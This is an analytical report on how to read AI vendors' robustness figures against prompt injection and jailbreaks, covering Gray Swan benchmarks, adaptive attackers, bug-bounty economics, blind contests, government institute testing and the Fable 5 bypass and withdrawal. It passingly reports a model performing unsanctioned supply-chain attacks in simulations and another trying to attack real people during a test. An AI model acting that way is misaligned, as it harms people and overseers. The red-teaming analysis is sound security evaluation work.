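Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card of September 1, 2026 reports results on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, which has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attacks try to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting it or sending money.

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
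| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a Gray Swan benchmark of almost the same size, which would put it close to the Gemini model.

Gray Swan used the same attacks on all the models in Anthropic's chart, but did not test them under equivalent conditions. It tested the Claude models without their special protection against prompt injection, but with the classifiers that block other dangerous uses. As Anthropic understands it, Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include additional safeguards.

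The average also obscures how much Fable 5.1's vulnerability depends on the task. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface, 0.3% when it was writing code and never when it was using other tools. The 4.1% figure is the relevant one for a company that wants an agent to click through its accounting software.

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones in the company's own test. The other 2.87% of indirect attacks worked, compared with the 0.21% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. If the two tests were the same, a customer who chose Sol after reading the Astra figure would face nearly 14 times the risk they expected from each attempt.

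Both companies have since released newer models (Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on November 9), so the figures for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 are only a starting point for judging Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The security company PromptArmor built the *FrontierBreach* benchmark from long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and attacks modelled on real ones. It describes the benchmark as the only known one on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that others miss. But if it is right, anyone relying on the other benchmarks would have seen an attack success rate of zero for a model that attackers could break.

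### One model, rates from 0% to 29.7%

A single system card can contain very different attack success rates for the same model. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 in June 2026 ranged from zero to nearly a third of attempts.

| Test of Mythos 5 | Protection | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's older benchmark | Not stated | 0.1% | 4.8% chance within 100 attempts |
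| Coding | No extra safeguards | 0.45% | 8 of 40 |
| Coding | With safeguards | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | No extra safeguards | 0.82% | 4 of 14 |
| Graphical interface | With safeguards | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Web browser | No extra safeguards | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
| Web browser | Safeguards then in use | 6.5% | 25 of 129 |
| Web browser | Updated safeguards | 0% | 0 of 129 |

A vendor could cite any of these as "the" success rate for prompt injection in the launch announcement or a sales presentation. A buyer who heard only 0.1% would have a very different impression from one who heard only 29.7%, though both numbers are correct.

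The attackers account for part of the difference. The benchmark replayed attacks from the earlier competition, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models had been near the best possible score on the benchmark for several releases. Mythos 5, its predecessor Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 all had an attack success rate of 0.1% on a single attempt, and differed only after 100 attempts, at 4.8%, 6.1% and 9.6% respectively. Professional red-teamers wrote the attacks for the browser test, and as its models became resistant to older attacks, Anthropic had repeatedly replaced them with stronger ones.

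The tasks and the counting also differed. The benchmark had 19 scenarios in which agents used software tools, while the browser test had 129 web environments. In the browser test, Anthropic counted only the injections that reached the model. This is the right way to measure the model's resistance, but the success rate across all attempted attacks would be somewhat lower, because sometimes the agent never opens the page containing the injection.

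The safeguards in use in June cut the browser attack success rate for Mythos 5 from 29.7% to 6.5%. For Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning, equivalent safeguards cut it from 31.5% to 0.5%. The two models were about equally vulnerable without safeguards, but with them Mythos 5 was 13 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.8. An outsider therefore can't assume that a safeguard will work as well on one model as it did on another.

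### The zero that followed a repair

The 0% in the last row comes from a retest. Anthropic saw that Mythos 5 was doing worse than its older models, developed updated safeguards in response and ran the same 129 scenarios again. Vendors should fix weaknesses and check the fixes, but once the designers have seen a test's results, that test is no longer a fair sample of future attacks. The new safeguards may fix the general weakness or only what these 129 scenarios exposed. Anthropic doesn't report how much the designers relied on the test's attacks.

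Even if the designers had never seen the scenarios, zero breaks in 129 would be consistent with attackers being able to break up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios within ten attempts, by the reasoning used earlier for hours without a break. After tuning to the test, the true share could be higher, and no formula can show by how much.

The updated safeguards also worked on other models, which is some evidence that they were not tailored to Mythos 5. With extended reasoning on, the attack success rate for the older Sonnet 4.6 fell from 24.7% to 1.16%, though attacks still succeeded in 7 of the 129 scenarios. When Anthropic published the result in June, it was still planning to add the updated safeguards to its products, so the product customers could buy then had a rate closer to the 6.5%.

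Anthropic got more reassuring results for the September card, when it tested its strongest protection, auto mode, in 110 browser environments. Auto mode checks what the agent reads for hidden instructions, and a separate classifier blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, and one succeeded against Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5. This suggests that the protection extends beyond the scenarios in the June test. However, the red-teamers had developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on the newer models. Nobody had adapted them to auto mode, so the results apply only to fixed attacks.

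The September results also show how much updating a test can change the measured success rate. Without special protection, attacks worked against Fable 5 in 6.04% of attempts, compared with 29.7% for Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic had changed the environments and attacks and now tested the model inside its Cowork product, so the drop does not mean the model had become five times as secure.

### Changing only the attacker

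The coding tests in the Fable 5.1 card give the clearest evidence that a success rate depends on the attacker. Gray Swan built a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran both versions on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The table gives the share of attempts that worked with extended reasoning on. The probes are an extra safeguard that inspects what the agent reads before the model acts on it.

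| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 2.05% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.42% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.39% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 0.09% | 15.76% |

The attack success rate for Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90%, although Opus 5 itself had not changed. Against the earlier attacker, Opus 5 looked about three times as resistant as Fable 5.1, but against the stronger one it was less resistant. So a buyer can't rely on fixed or outdated tests even to rank products correctly.

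With the probes on, the stronger attacker still broke 35 to 40 of the 40 scenarios, depending on the model. Counts this high hardly distinguish the products, so the success rate per attempt is more useful.

A reported success rate should therefore come with a measure of the attacker's preparation. Anthropic reports that the newer Shade trained for longer, but doesn't state how much longer or what the training cost. Buyers should plan for attackers this strong if the improvement took an extra weekend of computing, but if it took months of specialist work, perhaps only the most valuable targets need to worry for now.

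In these tests, many of the coding attacks set off Fable's cybersecurity classifier, which can send requests that look like dangerous hacking to an older model, usually Opus 4.8, to answer instead. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response, and 99% of those sent to Fable 5. The published rates for the two products therefore mostly measure Opus 4.8.

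This explains why Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which have the same underlying model, had such different results. The earlier type of attacker succeeded in 0.45% of attempts against Mythos 5 in June and 9.70% against Fable 5 in September. The June rate for Opus 4.8 was 7.03%, much closer to Fable 5's. In this test at least, a safeguard meant to stop users from misusing the product had made it easier for outsiders to use the product to attack its users.

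In the stronger attacker's test, about 64% of the requests to Fable 5.1 went to Opus 4.8, and nearly nine in ten of those attacks worked. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Those requests were not a random sample, because the classifier had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking, which may have included the most effective attacks. The relevant rate for a customer is the success rate against the whole product, including any older model that may answer. Anthropic writes that it is working on how its classifiers interact.

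### Do these tests give attackers too much?

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real attacks. Shade trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and every failed attempt makes detection more likely. Anthropic regards the results from the stronger version of Shade as a useful stress test, not an estimate of how often real attacks would work.

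Much of this is right. A company whose coding agent runs Opus 5 with the probes on should not expect 18% of all malicious instructions to succeed. Most will be far less thoroughly prepared than Shade's attacks, and many will be copies of old ones, which the newest models nearly always resist. For mass attacks like these, the low benchmark figures may be the better guide.

The argument about repeated attempts is weaker. Individual attacks on Opus 5 with probes succeeded 18.21% of the time, so an attacker as well prepared as Shade would often need only one or two attempts. A real attacker can also practise on an agent set up much like the target's. The vendor might notice the practice and close the attacker's account, but the target company would see only the finished attack. An attacker can also put one hidden instruction on a public web page and wait for many companies' agents to read it,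 without attacking any one company repeatedly.

Gray Swan trained the earlier version of Shade against older Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. A criminal attacking Fable 5.1 could practise on that same model, which is an advantage Shade didn't have.

The strongest part of Anthropic's case is that Shade was familiar with the scenarios. A real attacker could imitate a typical coding agent but would have to guess at the target's files, tools and instructions. Gray Swan could measure how much this matters by training Shade on 20 of the scenarios and testing it on the other 20. If the success rate against an unprotected Opus 5 stayed near 90%, that would show the attacks work on setups Shade had never seen. If it fell to 5%, that would show most of Shade's success came from its familiarity with the scenarios.

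## Bug bounties and outside testers

A success rate measures how often attacks work, but an attacker on a budget also cares how much it costs to find one that does. A bug bounty gives some evidence of that cost. If a vendor offers $25,000 for a working attack and nobody collects it, finding one may cost more than $25,000.

Stuart Schechter proposed measuring security this way in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), a few years before he and Ozment studied OpenBSD. He defined the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a weakness in it. Cryptographers already made similar estimates by pricing the cheapest equipment an attacker could buy. Schechter wanted to use a market to estimate the cost. A vendor would offer a reward for every new flaw in its product, and fix each one, until the reports stopped. The cost to break should then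 be at least as high as the reward, because anyone who could find another flaw for less would have a reason to do so.

The vendor could also offer to buy a single flaw in a competitor's product. If someone sold one for $100, the cost to break that product would be at most $100.

*Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) gives an invented example in which testers have found four flaws in SecureCompany's product, all since fixed, and a rival boasts that nobody has found any in its own. SecureCompany is offering $250 for any new flaw in its product. It then offers $100 for a flaw in the rival's product, and someone soon sells it one. SecureCompany's product looks more secure when judged by the price of a new flaw, even though it has had more known flaws than the rival's.

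In this example the sale is much stronger evidence than the unclaimed $250. It proves that a flaw exists and that somebody was willing to sell it for $100, but a reward can go unclaimed for many reasons. Even a sale calls for careful interpretation when the product is an AI model. Many people would report a biological-weapons jailbreak to the vendor for $25,000 but wouldn't sell it to a terrorist at any price, whereas Schechter assumed that a tester who reports a flaw for a given price would have sold it to a criminal for the same amount.

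### What an unclaimed $25,000 implies

Suppose a vendor offers $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, and skilled testers value their time at $100 an hour (an invented figure). The prize is then worth 250 hours of work. If finding a jailbreak takes less time than that on average, the search is profitable and somebody should claim the prize. So if many testers who work for money know about the prize and nobody claims it, a jailbreak probably takes more than 250 hours on average. Those testers have no financial reason to search whether the average is 300 hours or 30,000, so an unclaimed prize can't show which is closer to the truth.

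Less generous terms weaken even this conclusion. If testers see only a 50% chance that the vendor will accept a valid report and pay in full, the prize justifies only 125 hours of their work.

Competition also matters, because people have to learn a system before they can attack it. Suppose that takes 40 hours, that only the first finder gets paid, and that $n$ equally good testers enter. Each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. If a jailbreak takes one person $H$ hours of searching on average, the group will find one after about $H/n$ hours each. Entering is worthwhile only if

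$$\frac{25{,}000}{n} > 100\left(40 + \frac{H}{n}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad H < 250 - 40n$$

A tester who expects no rivals will enter if they expect the search to take less than 210 hours. If they expect four rivals, the limit falls to 50 hours, and if they expect six, they won't enter at all. A well-publicised prize could therefore go unclaimed because everyone assumed someone else would win it. Publishing the number of entrants would help, but Ozment advised vendors to keep the exact number secret so that testers couldn't agree to hold out for a higher reward.

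Testers don't work only for money. In Anthropic's two tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, payments came to about $20 and $15 per estimated hour, far below what a security consultant would charge. Some people presumably took part out of curiosity or for their reputation. A failed search can therefore take much more work than the prize would have paid for, which is one reason to count testers and attempts as well as dollars.

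Outsiders also have to compare the reward with what an attacker could gain. Schechter suggested that a system costing at least $1,000 to break might be strong enough to protect $100, unless the thief could spread the cost over ten or more thefts. The cost of finding a prompt injection is easy to spread this way. If a thief can make $5,000 from each company whose email agent he hijacks, five hijackings will cover a $25,000 search. Because attackers can spread their costs, Ozment compared the reward with the total value a product protects across all its customers. He expected that total to exceed the reward for almost any widely used product, and thought the reward was more useful for comparing products.

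### Conditions for trusting an unclaimed reward

An unclaimed reward is informative only if enough capable people tried to claim it. Schechter noted that testers' decisions to take part can depend more on how secure a product seems than on how secure it is. If a product has a formidable reputation, the reward might go unclaimed because few people bother to attack it.

Outside testers need adequate access, and Schechter wanted every tester to have "full and complete" access to the product. A vendor of ordinary software can send out copies, but most leading AI models run on the vendor's own computers, where it can limit the number of attempts or ban a suspicious account. Attackers face those limits too, but they can open new accounts or practise elsewhere, while honest testers usually obey the rules.

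A bounty's scope must also match what attackers want. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for biological jailbreaks asked for a single prompt that would get answers to all ten questions. An attacker could use a different prompt for each question, so failing to find one prompt that works on all ten would not rule out a serious break.

Testers have to believe they will be paid promptly and in full. A vendor can save money by calling a report a duplicate or playing down its severity. Schechter proposed that a trusted third party check the reports and rank the flaws. Ozment added that the third party should hold the prize money in advance.

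Finally, nobody else should be offering testers more than the bounty for a flaw. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a mathematical model of bug bounties, assumes that participants may attack the company themselves if the reward is too low. A dishonest tester can also collect the reward and then sell the flaw before the vendor fixes it. Ozment proposed withholding part of the payment if attackers exploited the flaw in the meantime, but he didn't think this would fully solve the problem.

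Participants choose where to look, even in a well-run bounty. In *Bug Bounties Are Not Security*, Schneier considers bounties a reasonable addition to a security programme but doesn't think they can replace hired testers. He borrows a comparison with a company that replaces its delivery trucks by throwing packages into the street and paying anyone who happens to deliver one. Hired testers can work through the dull parts of a product that bounty participants would probably skip.

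### What AI bounties pay for

The AI bounties and contests below differ in nearly every term that matters for Schechter's argument.

| Programme | What earns a reward | Money | Participants | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and HackerOne, May 2025 | Universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Up to $25,000 | Invited researchers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with unreleased classifiers |
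| Blind contest for Claude Sonnet 5, 2026 | Prompt injections in 11 scenarios | A prize pool of unstated size | Expert red-teamers | Several models with their names hidden |
| Gray Swan, October 2026 | Indirect prompt injections, with new scenarios each week | $300,000 in total | Competitors on a public platform | Models with their guardrails on |

The HackerOne programme comes closest to Schechter's design, because it offered a stated price for one kind of break. Anthropic (2025) gave participants early access to the classifiers and limited entry so that it could respond to reports quickly. But when it announced the end of the programme, it didn't give the number of participants or reports, or tell outsiders whether anyone had won the $25,000 reward. Its detailed paper on the preceding programme shows that it can release such results without helping attackers.

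The participants then moved to a new programme on Claude Opus 4, so the target changed as well. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal biological-weapons jailbreaks found on public forums or social media. This is sensible because the company can learn of jailbreaks whose discoverers never intended to report them.

Gray Swan's October contest offered a much larger sum, $300,000, but that was the total for all prizes, not the reward for one break. *Gray Swan revamps red-teaming contest for AI agents* (Nusca, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, sometimes on models without guardrails, and those participants sign nondisclosure agreements. The public may therefore never hear about some of the most informative tests.

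Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Fortune that contestants found it relatively easy to jailbreak every vendor's models in the first contest, in 2024. Attacking today's agents takes much more technical skill. That is a good sign for the products, but it also means fewer members of the public can win a prize.

Rules meant to keep a contest fair can make it less realistic, because criminals can automate their attacks, work together and live anywhere. In 2025, Gray Swan's rules required participants to write every attack by hand, without automated tools. They also barred participants from sharing jailbreaks before the prizes went out, and excluded people in Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba.

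### The blind contest

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, 2026, describes a one-week contest that the company held with Gray Swan. Expert red-teamers competed for prizes by attacking several companies' models without knowing which was which. The contest had four scenarios for coding, four for using other software tools and three for operating a graphical interface.

The success rates below are shares of attempts. The other columns convert them into a rough labour cost, assuming five minutes per attempt at an invented rate of $100 an hour.

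| Model | Success rate | Attempts per success | Rough cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% | About 530 | $4,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | About 530 | $4,400 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% | About 71 | $590 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% | About 32 | $270 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% | About 15 | $125 |

About one in seven attempts (14.29%) on the weakest model in the contest succeeded. The dollar amounts depend entirely on the assumptions, but the ratios between them don't. A successful attack on Sonnet 5 took about 35 times as many attempts as one on Gemini 3.5 Flash. These figures are averages, whereas Schechter's definition depends on the attacker with the lowest costs, who may need far fewer attempts than the average contestant.

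Because the models' names are hidden, testers can't concentrate on the one they expect to be easiest or avoid one because of its reputation. They also can't look up attacks that have worked on a particular model, although an experienced tester may recognise a model from its style. Each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model, so nobody could inflate a failure rate by repeating the same trick. But this rule may have lowered the measured rates, because the best attackers finished early and left more of the attempts to weaker ones.

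Gray Swan tested the Claude models without the extra protections in Anthropic's products, but tested the other companies' models in their production configurations, which may have included safeguards. If anything, this difference put Claude at a disadvantage, so it can't easily explain Claude's lead.

Anthropic still had a good deal of control, since it co-hosted the contest and published the results in its own system card. It didn't state how many people took part or how many attempts they made. A vendor in that position can leave out a poor result without readers knowing. Anthropic has, however, published some very bad results for its own models elsewhere, including an attack success rate above 90% against Opus 5.

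The choice of models and tasks also affects what a buyer can learn. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were absent from the contest because Anthropic had withdrawn them in response to a US export-control directive. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 tied, but the contest had no separate category for web browsing. In Anthropic's own browser test, without safeguards and with extended reasoning on, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. A company choosing between them for a browsing agent would have missed this 34-fold difference if it had looked only at the contest results.

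### External and independent

Everyone who competed for these prizes could be called an external tester, meaning someone who doesn't work for the vendor. An external tester can still have very little independence, which depends on how much the vendor controls what testers may attack, whether they get paid and what they may publish.

Gray Swan is external to the AI developers, but they are its customers and sponsor its contests. Its paper on the indirect-injection contest with 464 participants (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 31 authors: nine from Gray Swan, 17 from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and five from the British and American government institutes. Despite the developers' involvement, the paper reports successful attacks on every model, and their involvement probably made the scenarios more realistic. Still, the paper is better read as joint work by the industry and its testers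 than as an outside audit.

A contest can separate some of these roles. Gray Swan (2025) announced that the US institute would join its British counterpart in judging an earlier contest, which had $170,000 in prizes and support from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Having government judges decide what counts as a break is better than leaving it to the companies whose models are being attacked.

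### What the government institutes receive

UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is a US government body, so neither depends on AI companies for its existence. They have also had much better access than most bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gave them:

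- prototypes of safeguards before release
- versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected
- documents on the design of the safeguards and their known weaknesses
- the classifiers' scores while an attack was under way

With this access, testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to one layer of defence after another. They found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. At critical times, the company was in touch with the testers every day. Anthropic believes it needs both bounties, which bring in many varied reports, and specialist teams, which find the subtler problems.

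An outsider can't estimate residual risk from this, because Anthropic doesn't report how many jailbreaks the institutes found, how long each took or how well the last version they tested resisted attacks. Anthropic mentions agreements with both institutes but doesn't state whether these give it a say in what the institutes publish.

UK AISI publishes findings that vendors would probably prefer not to see. On September 28, 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which Anthropic's model had tried to attack real people during one of AISI's own tests. Publishing such findings about major developers, and about a failure in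 its own testing, shows that AISI has some independence.

However, these reports cover what the models do, not how well their safeguards resist attackers. AISI switched off GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity classifiers for its simulations. It took a similar step for its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, and warns there that the results don't reflect public use with safeguards on. To judge the safeguards' strength, outsiders have often had to rely on vendors' accounts of AISI's work, as with the seven universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent.

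### Why Mythos 5.1 went untested in Britain

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, to approved organisations in the United States. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing. The restriction to American customers didn't fully explain the exclusion, because Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations but let the institute test it (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

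A likely explanation emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) writes that a senior official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic appeared to have complied but declined to comment. Its pause on some external cybersecurity tests after the Mythos 5 incident may also have played a part, although Ticong reports no connection.

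The request covered more than one specialist product. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that it would also keep the institute from testing Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22. It didn't affect every model that month, since UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

The administration soon changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, October 12, 2026), a Reuters story based on a Telegraph report, said that American developers could again give the institute early access. The arrangement is voluntary.

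Public funding and freedom to criticise vendors did not help UK AISI while it had no model to test. It could still examine Mythos 5.1 later, but too late to get weaknesses fixed before customers began using the product. The missing test left those customers with one less source of evidence than they would have had for Mythos 5. It is not a sign that Mythos 5.1 was weak, because the most likely reason for it had nothing to do with the quality of the safeguards.

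## The Claude Fable 5 release of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and published results from several kinds of tests of its safeguards against hacking. Three days later, a US government order led the company to withdraw the model. Outsiders can therefore compare what they learned from each test on release day with what happened next.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model that is very good at hacking. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 built a working exploit for flaws in the Firefox browser in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safeguards are meant to keep the public from using this ability. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which helps decide whether to block it. Opus 4.8 usually answers the blocked requests instead, so an attacker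 who gets past the safeguards gains the difference in ability between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

### The 1,000 hours

In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". SecurityWeek, a trade publication, repeated the figure in its coverage.

The system card bases the figure on the public part of the bounty, which had received about 100,000 attempts by June 5. Anthropic believed these represented "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort", or about 36 seconds per attempt, but doesn't explain how it converted attempts into hours. The tasks took anything from a few actions to a long interaction, so either most attempts ended quickly or people ran several at once. At five minutes per attempt, as assumed above for the blind contest, the 100,000 attempts would amount to more than 8,000 hours.

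Nearly all of this effort went into the public competition, where participants attacked Opus 4.8, protected by safeguards similar to Fable 5's. The classifier was the same, but Anthropic had trained a separate probe for Opus 4.8 because a probe has to fit the model whose activity it reads. Only the private competition used Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. At 36 seconds each, they would have taken 20 hours in total, although a submission in the private competition may have taken much longer.

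By the earlier rule for campaigns that find nothing, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are consistent with an average of about one every 330 hours, and 20 hours without one are consistent with about one every seven hours. The 330-hour figure applies to Fable 5 only if its probe is about as hard to fool as Opus 4.8's, which is plausible but untested.

Anthropic lists several limits on the bounty. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't automate attacks on a large scale, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Identity checks and the short duration reduced the number of attempts on Fable 5. The private competition was so difficult that Anthropic decided to continue it with hourly pay, partly to keep people interested, so testers giving up may partly explain the lack of reports.

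The public competition did produce two task-specific jailbreaks, each of which unblocks a single task. Both were on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses, and each needed adjustments specific to its task. The success rate was very low, at one per 50,000 attempts, but the launch post's sentence about universal jailbreaks leaves it out.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gave a larger figure. It said that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had tested the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total". This is consistent with the earlier figure because it covers more testers. But an outsider can't divide the new total between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, or between the early and final versions of the safeguards.

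### The other tests in the system card

The rest of the card's section on safeguards describes much smaller efforts, some of which achieved more.

| Tester | Stated effort | System attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | No jailbreaks |
| UK AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | Harmful answers, then some multi-step tasks |
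| Trajectory Labs | Two efforts of about five days | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | Not specified | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | No figure | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | 30 public jailbreaks | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | No harmful request answered |
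| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | Fable 5 | 5% of tasks completed |

UK AISI found a jailbreak in a few hours that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task, and were still working on that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

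UK AISI warned that its time and effort were "not a measure of the relative robustness" of the safeguards. The testing window was short, and the testers had to spend some of the two days adapting their methods to long tasks in which the model uses tools, work they wouldn't have to repeat on the next product. A buyer can conclude that skilled people had already got past the launch safeguards in some cases, but not that Fable 5 was weaker than a product that UK AISI had taken a week to break, or that an attacker would need two days to get equally far.

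Fable 5 answered none of the unnamed partner's harmful single-turn questions, with or without the 30 public jailbreaks, and the partner considered these safeguards the strongest it had tested. Yet UK AISI had got harmful answers despite the launch safeguards within hours. The most likely explanation is that the partner used fixed attacks, while UK AISI developed its own.

Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8, protected by Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The firm had developed the method against an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it to the launch configuration. It also got past the safeguards on several simpler tasks, but those methods didn't work on other tasks. It then spent about five days on another approach without finding a universal jailbreak. The Firefox result seems more serious than anything from the bounty's 100,000 attempts.

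Anthropic's tests with an automated attacker give the clearest comparison between products. The attacker completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its normal safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. Unlike the bounty's participants, the attacker could go back and try again after a block. This is good evidence that Fable 5 was harder to misuse than the models already on sale.

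The 5% figure may make the classifiers look stronger than they are. Anthropic built the attacker to help improve its classifiers, and it trained the classifiers on attacks from internal automated red-teamers. If this attacker was one of them, the classifiers had already been trained on its style of attack. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of tasks, so 5% could mean one task out of 20.

The card also contains a forecast, which is rare in this kind of document. Anthropic didn't expect the classifiers to be perfect, but it expected them to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The forecast specifies the attackers and roughly how long they have, but not what counts as failure. UK AISI had already refuted it within hours if any harmful answer counts, but it had not been refuted by launch if only a universal jailbreak counts.

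### What people found after the launch

Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5 and posted screenshots on topics including cybersecurity and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also argued that getting a model to continue after a refusal leaves the separate classifiers in place.

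The dispute is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. A model's trained refusals are a safeguard too, so getting past them can count as a jailbreak even if the classifiers still work. But the launch claim was about universal jailbreaks, and the screenshots, as SecurityWeek describes them, don't show one. Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content, though the company was judging its own product.

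An academic-style evaluation followed on June 16. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The AI Security Lab at AI4I built the attack software, which generated hundreds of thousands of attempts. Three AI models then voted on every apparent success. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most attacks, but the paper concludes that the remaining weakness is larger than overall averages suggest.

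This is consistent with the bounty result. The study covers many kinds of harm, while the bounty asked for hacking tasks, and many separate attacks can succeed without any single method working on everything.

The most important finding came from Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with cloud computing and has invested at least $13 billion in it. Within two days of the launch, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon reported this to Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan 2026, *The week that changed AI*).

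### The export controls of June 12

The next day, officials pressed Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Shortly after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

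Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of exploit code. As a safety margin, Anthropic had set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. In its view, Amazon had bypassed only this margin and had not reached the model's dangerous abilities.

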